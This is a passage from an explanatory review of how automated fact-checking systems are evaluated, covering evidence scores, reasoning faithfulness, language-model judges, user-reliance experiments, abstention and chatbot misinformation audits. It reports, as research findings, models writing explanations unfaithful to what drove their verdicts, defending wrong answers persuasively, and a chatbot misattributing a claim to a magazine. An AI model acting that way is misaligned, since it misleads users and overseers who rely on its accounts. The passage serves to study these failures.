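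With GPT-4o as the judge, the rank correlation with verdict agreement was 0.24 on AVeriTeC, about half of Ev2R's. On FEVER it was 0.46, higher than Ev2R's 0.37, and on VitaminC it was 0.01. The VitaminC figure is low because the dataset pairs nearly identical sentences that have opposite verdicts. Both sentences address the claim fully, so both get full marks, and the measure doesn't distinguish the one that agrees with the reference. False evidence on the web can also get full marks, since it can address every part of a claim.

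Another check is to give someone the claim and the evidence, ask for a verdict, and see whether it matches the system's. Raters in the AVeriTeC competitions gave such a verdict before they compared the evidence with the gold version. It would be better to hide the system's verdict from raters, but those in 2024 could see it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. When raters in 2024 thought the evidence did not settle the claim, the systems had answered "refuted" in 60% of cases and "supported" in 12%. In the 2025 results of Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, the shares were 41% and 30%. In both years, then, the systems gave a definite verdict in roughly seven out of ten cases where raters thought the evidence did not justify one.

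This check comes close to what a user would want to know, and it doesn't penalise unusual sources. But it takes a person's time, and a language model used instead might fill gaps in the evidence from its own memory. The check also can't detect what the system left out. If a system reports only that Gates owns a farm and that the farm grows potatoes for McDonald's, a reader may well agree with its verdict of "supported" on a broad version of the rumour, because the evidence doesn't mention the other growers.

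## How to score the reasoning and the written justification

A system can find good evidence and give the correct verdict but justify it badly. Suppose a post claims that a new sugar tax forced a factory to close. The tax took effect on 1 April 2021 and the factory closed on 3 May. The system finds a company notice that gives the closing date as 03/05/2021 and a government list showing that the factory was exempt. The exemption refutes the claim. But the system reads the date in the American order, as 5 March, and its justification is that the tax can't be to blame because the factory closed before it took effect.

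The verdict matches the label, and the list of exemptions earns the system a good evidence score. But the argument depends on a misread date and fails once the date is corrected. It would be weak even if the factory had closed in March, since a company may close a factory because it expects a tax. On another claim, the same misreading could lead to a wrong verdict. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorts the mistakes of a small model trained to verify claims, and the main types include confusion about time and confident reasoning that the document doesn't support.

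### Soundness, coverage and faithfulness

A justification is sound if each step follows from the evidence and the steps before it, which isn't true of the argument about the factory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking the steps as well as the answer, because most problems have many solutions and you can't tell from a correct answer whether the model took a shortcut.

Coverage is whether the text addresses every part of the claim. If the post had also said that 300 people lost their jobs, a justification that dealt only with the tax could be sound throughout and still leave half the claim unchecked. *When Verification Fails* (2026) found that when models' reasoning about clinical trials led to a wrong verdict, it had typically stopped after the most prominent condition in the claim.

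A justification is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. A system might reject the claim about the factory because posts that blame taxes are often false, and then write a sound and complete argument from the list of exemptions. That argument would help a reader check this verdict, but it wouldn't help them predict how the system will treat the next claim. A faithful justification can also describe a bad method, such as judging claims by their tone.

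### Comparing the text with a published fact-check

The cheapest measures compare the system's justification with one that a fact-checker wrote. ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summarising, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps. In its simplest form:

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared sequence ÷ (words in the system's text + words in the reference)

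A word-overlap score is 1 if the written justification is identical to the reference, such as "The factory was exempt from the tax", and 0 if the two have no words in common.

| System's sentence | Shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The factory was not exempt from the tax | 7 words | 0.93 |
| The tax did not apply to the plant | 2 words | 0.27 |

The sentence that contradicts the reference scores more than three times as high as the one that agrees with it.

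BERTScore replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. It can match "plant" with "factory", so it penalizes paraphrases less. But adding "not" still lowers the score only slightly, because it is one word among many. Scores also tend to be close together, which makes it hard to tell a good justification from a poor one.

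An entailment model is better suited to detecting contradictions, because it estimates whether one statement follows from another. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) applies an entailment score to the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. The score measures how consistent the trace is with the full fact-checking article and how much of the article the trace covers. It therefore assesses both soundness and coverage, but only against one article.

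A system that refutes the claim by a different valid route will score poorly. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) shows that this matters in practice. It breaks the reasoning in scientific fact-checks into linked steps, compares a model's steps with an expert's, and separately checks whether the steps that differ are relevant, sufficient and grounded in the evidence. Many of them were valid alternatives. Scoring the reasoning also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3-32B gave the best verdicts, but GPT-5's reasoning was closer to the experts'. GPT-5's lead in reasoning is less certain than the finding that different routes can be valid, because one of the researchers did the human annotation alone, knowing which model had written what, and GPT-5 may have memorised more of the published fact-checks.

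### Language models as judges

A language-model judge receives the text and a list of criteria, sometimes with a reference, and returns a rating, often from 1 to 5. Researchers write the criteria in ordinary language, so they can include qualities that word overlap can't measure, such as whether a step in the reasoning is speculation. Some judges need no reference, so they work on new claims. Sahitaj and colleagues scored the justifications of their Llama models with TIGERScore, a language model trained to list the errors in a text and deduct points for each. Justifications from the larger models scored higher.

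The main danger is that a judge will reward prose that merely sounds right, and how serious this is depends on the question the judge is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate 2,800 explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were true, the judges passed nearly everything, and their ratings barely tracked the explanations' fidelity, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when one judge was asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, it scored 0.97 at separating explanations that met this test from the rest. For the factory, "Does the argument still hold if the closing date is 3 May?" would probably be a better question than "Is this justification correct?"

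Evidence from other fields on whether judges agree with people is mixed. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), judges rating explanations of software failures agreed well with people about causes and remedies but less well about brevity. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement with a legal expert on 30 documents, and the models often contradicted one another about the same document. In fact-checking, Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen arguments, and a fifth of those that passed were clearly wrong.

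Researchers can test a judge before they rely on it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of software security, plants known errors in sound reasoning and counts how many the judge detects. In a fact-check, the planted error could be a changed date, a dropped "not" or a figure attributed to the wrong country. Some steps don't need a judge, because a program can recalculate a percentage or confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page. *Measuring AI Reasoning* treats judging by criteria as weaker evidence, for use where mechanical checks aren't possible.

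Another approach is to measure how well raters can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones when given the answers with their justifications. A model scores badly if it defends its errors as persuasively as its correct answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used this test with human and language-model raters, and existing models scored badly with both.

### Three scores for one system

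Sahnan and colleagues' CO-FACTCHECKER lets a person correct a model's reasoning. The model searches for evidence and produces a verdict, a short explanation and a reasoning trace. The person comments on the trace, an editing program deletes or rewrites the faulty steps, and the model continues from the edited version. In an ordinary dialogue, the faulty steps stay in the conversation and the model writes a new trace after each comment.

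In the automatic tests, GPT-4o mini played the part of the person. The researchers scored the verdict, the explanation and the trace separately. The table shows results on ExClaim, a set of 987 claims from four fact-checking sites. The last two columns show average correctness ratings, out of 5, from the judge model Prometheus-2 on 300 of the claims.

| System | Verdict (F1) | Explanation (ROUGE-L) | Explanation (BERTScore) | Trace (entailment) | Judge, explanation | Judge, trace |
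|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheckGPT | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 4.09 | 3.19 |
| Base model alone | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 4.08 | 3.32 |
| Deep research agent | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.83 | No trace | 4.11 | No trace |
| Base model with dialogue | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 4.14 | 2.64 |
| CO-FACTCHECKER | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 4.25 | 3.64 |

The three kinds of score often rank systems differently. Dialogue improved the base model's verdicts but lowered both scores for its traces. The deep research agent gave better verdicts than the base model, but its explanations shared less of the fact-checkers' wording. BERTScore hardly varied.

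The judge gave the explanations of all five systems in the table scores above 4, which its instructions define as "mostly correct", even where the F1 for verdicts was 0.16. A judge that rewards confident, well-organised prose would be expected to give such scores. But the labels may also explain part of the gap. Fact-checkers' labels can be as close together as "partly false" and "missing context", so an explanation can be right about the facts when the system's label is one step off. The judge also gave the traces lower scores, so it didn't approve of everything.

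The gains for CO-FACTCHECKER also need careful interpretation, because GPT-4o mini had access to the published fact-check and the correct label when it wrote its comments. A trace edited to suit those comments will resemble the article, so the rise in entailment from 0.26 to 0.36 does not measure how well the system reasons alone. The comparison with dialogue is fairer because both received comments from the same source. CO-FACTCHECKER led by four F1 points in that comparison, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 12).

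Its entailment score was 13 points higher than dialogue's, but this lead depends partly on which text counts as the trace. The researchers had scored only the trace from the last round of dialogue. When they joined the traces from all the rounds, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.29, and a summary of the joined text scored 0.32. The joined text still contained the steps that the comments had criticised, so a higher entailment score can come from including more of the article's content, even when bad steps remain.

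### Whether the text reflects what produced the verdict

None of the scores in the table measures faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning influenced the verdict. The order in which a model writes its output sometimes answers part of that question. The models that Sahitaj and colleagues tested wrote an analysis, then a verdict, then an explanation for the reader. The explanation can't have influenced the verdict, because it was written afterwards. The analysis could have, but coming first doesn't prove that it did.

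*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness as how well the concepts an explanation implies were influential match those that actually were. To find the actual influences, Matton uses a second language model to rewrite the question with one concept changed, and a statistical model to estimate how much each change affects the answer. Evidence ablation is a related test. If a system's explanation attributes its verdict on the factory to the closing date, but the verdict stays the same whatever the date, the explanation is unfaithful. On medical questions, Matton found explanations that were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

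*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable results. It measures how much better other models predict a model's behaviour when they can read its explanations. The explanations from every model tested helped, so they do carry information about how a model decides, but even the best model's explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

The two results are compatible, because an explanation can include some of the real influences and leave out others. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary with the task and the model. Anyone who claims that a system's justifications are faithful should therefore say which test they used.

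### What fact-checkers want from an explanation

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for *Show Me the Work*. The most prominent theme was that others must be able to repeat a check. The interviewees publish links to their sources and tools so that readers can retrace their steps, and some avoid paid tools for the same reason. To meet this standard, an automated system would have to list its search terms and the sources it consulted, explain why it chose those sources, and point to the passage or video frame its verdict is based on.

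They also wanted reasons for uncertainty. Several didn't know how to interpret a confidence score, and one said that "70%" with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He would rather read that a key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. The system should also describe any missing information so that a fact-checker can ask an official or an academic about it. ROUGE-L and BERTScore don't measure any of this directly, but a reader can check most of it with a short list of questions.

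Interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation must be faithful to how the tool works. Three wanted explanations they could easily understand and pass on to readers, even if the tool worked differently inside. Another worried that a tool might make up the method it describes. The interviewees also said that their own research can be chaotic and that the published explanation leaves out some of the steps. Sahnan and colleagues use the full article as a stand-in for the expert's reasoning, although it is a tidied account of that reasoning. A trace that records a dead end may therefore lose points for not resembling the article, even if it is a better record of the work.

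The ten interviews show that what makes an explanation good depends on its reader. A fact-checker may need the search terms, which would be clutter for someone deciding whether to share a post. But ten interviews can't establish how common the interviewees' views are, and people don't always use what they ask for.

Researchers often don't say who that reader is. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, analysed how 100 highly cited papers described the purpose of their work and found vague accounts in 56%. Among accounts that included producing justifications, only one in sixteen mentioned who would use the system's output. They argue that this vagueness shields the work from criticism and keeps intended users from giving feedback. Leaving the reader unstated also makes scores hard to interpret. Prometheus-2, for instance, is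 instructed to judge whether an explanation is easy to understand, but not for whom.

*Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) repeated the analysis on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024, using a language model to classify them. The share that aimed to generate justifications had risen from 9.0% to 21.6%, and the share that aimed to replace human fact-checkers had fallen from 24.0% to 3.9%. The classifier makes many mistakes on individual papers, but changes this large are probably real. As more systems write for human fact-checkers, it becomes more important to score their writing by what those readers need.

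### Reading by experts

An expert reader can assess soundness and coverage together, accept an unexpected route to the verdict, and notice faults missing from a list of criteria. Expertise seems to matter. In *FACT5*, Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025) first asked people without fact-checking experience to evaluate their system's output. These readers overwhelmingly agreed with it, although the system's balanced accuracy on the first attempt was only 0.25 with one language model and 0.27 with another. The researchers dropped this evaluation as uninformative and recommended using journalists or fact-checkers.

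Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers tested CO-FACTCHECKER on claims from a pool of 14. Each gave three rounds of comments both through trace editing and through dialogue. Overall they preferred trace editing because its traces were more useful and the work was less tiring, but they also reported ties and cases where both versions performed badly. They rated the practical usefulness of such collaboration at 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential".

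The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. The model often failed to notice that its evidence was insufficient, and speculated about the missing details. It also confused what a person had said with a journalist's interpretation of it, which the participants considered unacceptable in a fact-check. In one case the editing program misunderstood a comment, and the reasoning went so far wrong that it was hard to recover. An average score for traces would not reveal any of these problems to a developer. But five participants are too few to show how frequent the problems are.

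Expert review doesn't require labels. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, November 2026) describes running an AI agent overnight on 82 photos posted on X, after which Caulfield read all the checks. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found an interview implying that the two met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and the Xbox version didn't reach North American shops until June 2005. For a photo of the actor John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original picture from a film set and matched the background details.

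Scoring only labels such as "fake" would give the agent one point for each photo. By reading the checks, Caulfield could see that the first verdict had two independent grounds, so an error in one would not undo it. A careful reader can also see that the Xbox copies show that the picture doesn't date from 2004, but not that a program generated it. For that, the agent relied on distorted lettering. Caulfield knew of stronger evidence, which the agent had no means of reading. The image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks AI-generated content.

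Caulfield called the checks brilliant and predicted that by mid-2027 every fact-checker would be supervising a largely automated process. The examples make it credible that the agent can do work that would take a person hours, but they don't show how often it fails. Caulfield built the agent, was the only reader, chose which checks to publish and gave no count of errors, while acknowledging that the output still needs human validation. There was also no control, such as checks of the same photos by a person or another system, to test whether reading the checks this way can separate good work from bad. Caulfield could test this with fairly little effort by altering a date or a source in some of the 82 checks and giving the whole set to a fact-checker who doesn't know which ones have changed.

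## How to measure whether a system helps the people who use it

Even a sound check with a correct verdict is of little use if readers misunderstand it or ignore it. To find out whether a system helps, researchers can ask one group of people to judge claims alone and another to judge the same claims with the system's output. How often the second group is right depends on the system's accuracy, a, and on what people do with its verdicts:

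users' accuracy = a × (users' accuracy when the system is right) + (1 − a) × (users' accuracy when the system is wrong)

Suppose one system is right on 85% of claims and always writes persuasively. Its readers reach the correct answer 90% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, so their accuracy is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.795. A second system is right on only 80% of claims, but the evidence it gives is visibly thin when it is wrong. Its readers also reach the correct answer 90% of the time when it is right, but they do so 60% of the time when it is wrong. Their accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84, which is higher than that of the first system's readers even though the second system is less accurate.

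In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found this kind of over-reliance in an experiment with 80 crowd workers that compared a language model's explanations with search results as aids to checking claims. People benefited from the explanations, except when the explanations were wrong but convincing. The researchers concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages, especially where a mistake would be serious.

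The experiment used a language model from 2023, and today's models make fewer mistakes. That raises a, but we can't infer from this how readers respond to the remaining mistakes. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Both seem more likely when errors are rare.

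### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether 40 real headlines about American politics were likely to be true. ChatGPT 3.5 is much older than the models in their 2025 study of PolitiFact claims. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, which reports the headline study, appeared in *PNAS* in 2024.

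| | ChatGPT said true | Unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, some could click to see it, some saw a fact-check written by a person, and a control group saw only the headlines. The outcome was discernment:

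discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

For sharing, the formula uses the headlines people were willing to share. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points:

| Fact-check | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's, always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT's, shown on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Written by a person | +18.1 | +9.0 |

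None of the changes with ChatGPT was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the largest change runs from −10.0 to 0.9. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT made people worse at judging headlines overall. But it also provides no evidence that ChatGPT made them better, even though ChatGPT gave correct verdicts on 18 of 20 false headlines.

Most of the harm the researchers found came from two effects on six headlines, which account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. Earlier research had suggested that readers may take an uncertain fact-check to mean "false", but these participants did the opposite. Their reading was reasonable in one way, since 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true.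 Because only two were false, the 9.1-point effect may not hold for other false headlines.

A program that produced fact-checks as clear and correct as the human ones might help people just as much. The human checks were right about every headline, opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, so the gain from them doesn't show that fact-checks need a human author. DeVerna and colleagues also recruited the group that saw these checks a year later than the others, in 2024.

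ChatGPT's label accuracy on the 40 headlines was 21 ÷ 40, or 0.53, if "unsure" counts as wrong. On a test where nine claims in ten were false, the same accuracy rates for true and false claims would give 0.83 overall. A developer who tested ChatGPT on an archive with few true claims could easily miss the errors that misled people.

Usage data can also mislead a developer. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, participants who chose to open its check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't open it. The check probably didn't cause this. Participants chose which checks to open, and may have opened them for headlines they already believed. A randomly assigned control group avoids this problem.

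### What people can do when the system is gone

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn to check claims by using the fact-checking program of the same name, from the National University of Singapore. The program's macro-F1 on AVeriTeC was 0.57, higher than that of the three older baselines in the comparison.

The 961 participants, all in the United States, were in one of four groups. The "summary" group read Althea's verdict and its sources. The "exploratory" group chose among tools that examined the source, found earlier fact-checks or gathered arguments on both sides, and gave their own judgement along the way. A third group searched the web without Althea, and a control group read unrelated news. About ten days later, those who returned judged claims without any help:

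| Group | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Althea raised people's accuracy by about 25 points in the first session, whether they read a finished verdict or explored the evidence. On new claims ten days later, people who had used Althea did no better or worse than those who had read unrelated news, so there is no evidence here that the system damaged their ability to check claims.

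The result for people who searched for themselves is striking but less reliable. The researchers recruited this group later, not at random alongside the others, and only 46% returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Its members also scored slightly higher on new claims without tools than they had in the first session, when they could search the whole web. The news group's scores suggest that the two sets of claims were about equally hard. One short session of searching seems unlikely to have taught people so much, so those who returned may have been better at the task already. Churina and colleagues report that the advantage remains after a worst-case adjustment for people who dropped out, but the adjustment can't rule out other differences between the groups.

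There is some evidence that people come to depend on such help. Churina and colleagues cite a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which conversations with an AI system improved people's judgement of news at first, but their unaided accuracy had fallen significantly after four weeks. Only 67 people completed the study. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found AI and search equally good at teaching people about politics. These results don't conflict, because knowing more about an issue is different from being able to check a new claim. Searching can also mislead people, as Aslett and colleagues found that it can make them more likely to believe false articles.

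A teacher should care most about the last column of the table. The first column is the better measure for someone who has to decide today whether to forward a photo, because that person needs the correct answer now.

### Trust is not the same as help

Researchers often ask users how much they trust a system. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State researchers. The 291 participants, all in the United States, saw six headlines in simulated social media posts, with labels attributing the fact-check to an AI system or to people. The fact-check cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation.

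Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. They thought AI was objective and accurate but lacked human judgement, and these beliefs offset each other's effect on trust. They expected AI to be better at spotting suspicious wording and people to be better at comparing sources. They also preferred some explanation to none.

The experiment measured trust, not whether people became more accurate. Trust is useful only when it goes to the right verdicts, which suggests a simple measure:

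appropriate reliance = share of correct verdicts users accept − share of wrong verdicts users accept

In the opening example, which has two possible verdicts, readers of the persuasive system accept 90% of its correct verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones, a difference of 10 percentage points. Readers of the less accurate system accept 90% and 40%, a difference of 50 points. A survey of trust alone would probably rate the persuasive system higher.

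### Declining to answer

A system can avoid some errors by giving no verdict when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. It requires two scores:

coverage = claims with a definite verdict ÷ all claims

accuracy on answered claims = correct definite verdicts ÷ claims with a definite verdict

ChatGPT gave a definite verdict on 25 of the 40 headlines and was right on 21 of those 25, so its coverage was 0.63 and its accuracy on answered claims was 0.84.

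Suppose a test has 80 easy claims and 20 hard ones, each either true or false. Two systems each get 76 of the easy claims right. One also answers the hard claims and gets 9 right, about as many as guessing would. The other declines to answer any of the hard claims.

| | Answers everything | Declines the hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 85 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts | 15 | 4 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.85 | 0.76 |
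| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on answered claims | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The first system scores nine points higher on label accuracy but gives almost four times as many wrong verdicts. The second is safer for anyone who will act on the answer without checking it, because it declines the claims it is likely to get wrong. If the first system declined 20 claims at random, it would still give about 12 wrong verdicts, and its accuracy on answered claims would stay at 0.85. Coverage has to appear next to accuracy on answered claims, because a system could get a perfect score by answering only one very easy claim.

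Declining also differs from a verdict of "not enough evidence". That verdict is a conclusion about the evidence. It can be right or wrong, and a system may reach it with high confidence.

NewsGuard's audits show how much depends on the treatment of unanswered questions. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the company reports how often ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) also uses a "fail rate", which adds non-answers to repeated falsehoods. The last three rows below follow from the first two:

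| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate | 49% | 35% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

Over the year, the chatbots repeated nearly twice as many false claims, but they also refuted more of them and had a lower fail rate. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to companies giving their chatbots web access and making them decline fewer questions. Among the answers the chatbots gave, the share that repeated a falsehood rose by about a third, so the near-doubling comes partly from answering more questions. The yearly trend is also uncertain, because the rate of repeated falsehoods was 20% in July 2025 and rose by 15 points in a single month, nearly as much as over the whole year.

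### What each error costs

Whether a system should decline to answer depends on how much the missing answer harms the user. Suppose a wrong verdict does 1 unit of harm and no answer does d units. In the example with 20 hard claims, the system that answers everything does 15 units of harm and the one that declines them does 4 + 20d, so declining is better when d is below 0.55. The value of d is small for a reader who can easily ask someone else, but it may be large for an editor with ten minutes to decide on a story.

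Wrong verdicts differ in cost too. A false alarm is a true claim that the system calls false, and a miss is a false claim that it calls true. Suppose two systems check 50 true claims and 50 false ones:

| | Lenient system | Suspicious system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2 | 16 |
| Misses | 14 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | 72 | 36 |
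| Total cost if a false alarm costs 5 | 24 | 84 |

The suspicious system is better for a newsroom that uses it to pick claims for reporters to investigate. A false alarm wastes some of a reporter's time, but if the system passes a false claim as true, nobody will investigate it. The lenient system is better for a platform that automatically hides posts, since each false alarm hides a true post.

The number of true claims matters as much as the harm each error does. DeVerna and colleagues point out that trustworthy content is far more common than misinformation. If 50 of every 1,000 headlines were false, a system with ChatGPT's rates in their experiment would correctly label 45 of those false, but it would also label 190 true headlines false. About four out of five "false" labels would be wrong, even though the system caught 90% of the false headlines. The rates come from 40 headlines and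 an old model, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that checks a large number of mostly true claims.

### Confidence

To decline the right claims, a system needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually group verdicts by confidence and calculate:

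calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose a system gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second. The calibration error is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.06.

A good confidence score has to be calibrated and also differ between correct and wrong verdicts. The system was right on 72 of the 100 claims, so it could have reported 72% confidence every time and had a calibration error of 0, but those scores wouldn't have shown users which verdicts to double-check.

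If a wrong verdict is five times as bad as no answer, a calibrated system should answer only when its chance of error is below 20%. With the system above, a rule that allowed verdicts at 90% confidence would let through verdicts that are wrong one time in five. Ordinary readers may not know how to use a percentage, though, and the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the reasons for uncertainty instead.

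### Asking the same question again

Most tests give a system each claim once, but chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Suppose one chatbot is always right on 90 claims out of 100 and always wrong on the other 10, while another has a 90% chance of being right each time it checks any claim. Both have an average accuracy of 0.90. If they check each claim five times, the first chatbot will be right all five times on 90 claims, and the second on about 59, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

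A user can catch many of the second chatbot's mistakes by asking again, but this precaution doesn't work with the first chatbot, which repeats its mistakes every time. Consistency is therefore worth measuring, as long as nobody mistakes it for accuracy.

Google DeepMind's test *Humanity's First Exam* measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. This standard is demanding, since a chatbot that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering a question correctly 100 times in a row.

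In October 2026, Full Fact published the first results of a chatbot benchmark in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

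Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question. Full Fact found clear failures in a handful of cases, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. Communicating uncertainty is part of the transparency criterion rather than a separate one, along with citing good sources, admitting limitations and separating fact from opinion. A chatbot could therefore do badly on transparency because of poor citations, even if it expressed the right amount of doubt.

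Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied to all of it. The same answer can be correct for a reader in England and wrong for one in Scotland, and a single label per question would not capture that difference.

Consistency and timeliness can also conflict, because a chatbot should change its answer when the facts change or better evidence appears. In Full Fact's earlier trial, Grok first said, wrongly, that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had accused the UK of losing its "moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this but added that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York. Someone has to read both answers to see that the second fixed one mistake and introduced another.

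### Grading the whole answer

A chatbot's answer may contain a correct verdict that few people will notice. NPR and NewsGuard tried to account for this in their August 2026 test of six chatbots and four search engines. They took 15 false stories and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, one question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

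NPR's reviewers checked whether each answer began by giving a correct yes or no or challenging the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They counted an answer that met all three criteria as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and anything else as "muddled".

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all of them rejected the premise about the monastery. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. Google's debunked the stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions, so their result is based on few answers.

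One of Meta AI's answers shows why the opening of an answer matters. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. An evaluator who counted any expression of doubt would have given the answer some credit, but many readers would have stopped before that paragraph.

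To compare AI with ordinary search, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The rule favors search engines, because a page passes with one accurate link even if users click on another. The chatbots' lead is therefore probably real.

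Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The second objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users are misled. All 15 stories in the test were false, so a chatbot that rejected every premise would have scored perfectly. NPR also checked only the central facts of each answer, not every sentence. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources.

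Scores for whole answers depend heavily on how many criteria an answer must meet. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. At least 54% therefore failed only because of bias or sources, which take more judgement to assess than a wrong date does. States United's *AI and Elections* found that answers to voters' questions remained incomplete and inconsistent even as accuracy improved.

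Reporting results for each criterion separately avoids some of this confusion. The Open Data Institute did this when it tested 11 models on questions about British public services, using a dataset of more than 22,000 questions and answers. It measured how factual the answers were, how often the models declined to answer, and how long-winded they were. A department that wants short, cautious answers can then choose a different model from a department that wants every question answered.

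### Time saved and errors caught

Professional fact-checkers can correct a system's draft before anyone else sees it. For them, the useful measures are how much time the system saves and how many of its errors they catch. If they have to redo every rejected draft by hand, then:

time saved per claim = time by hand − time to review a draft − (share of drafts rejected × time by hand)

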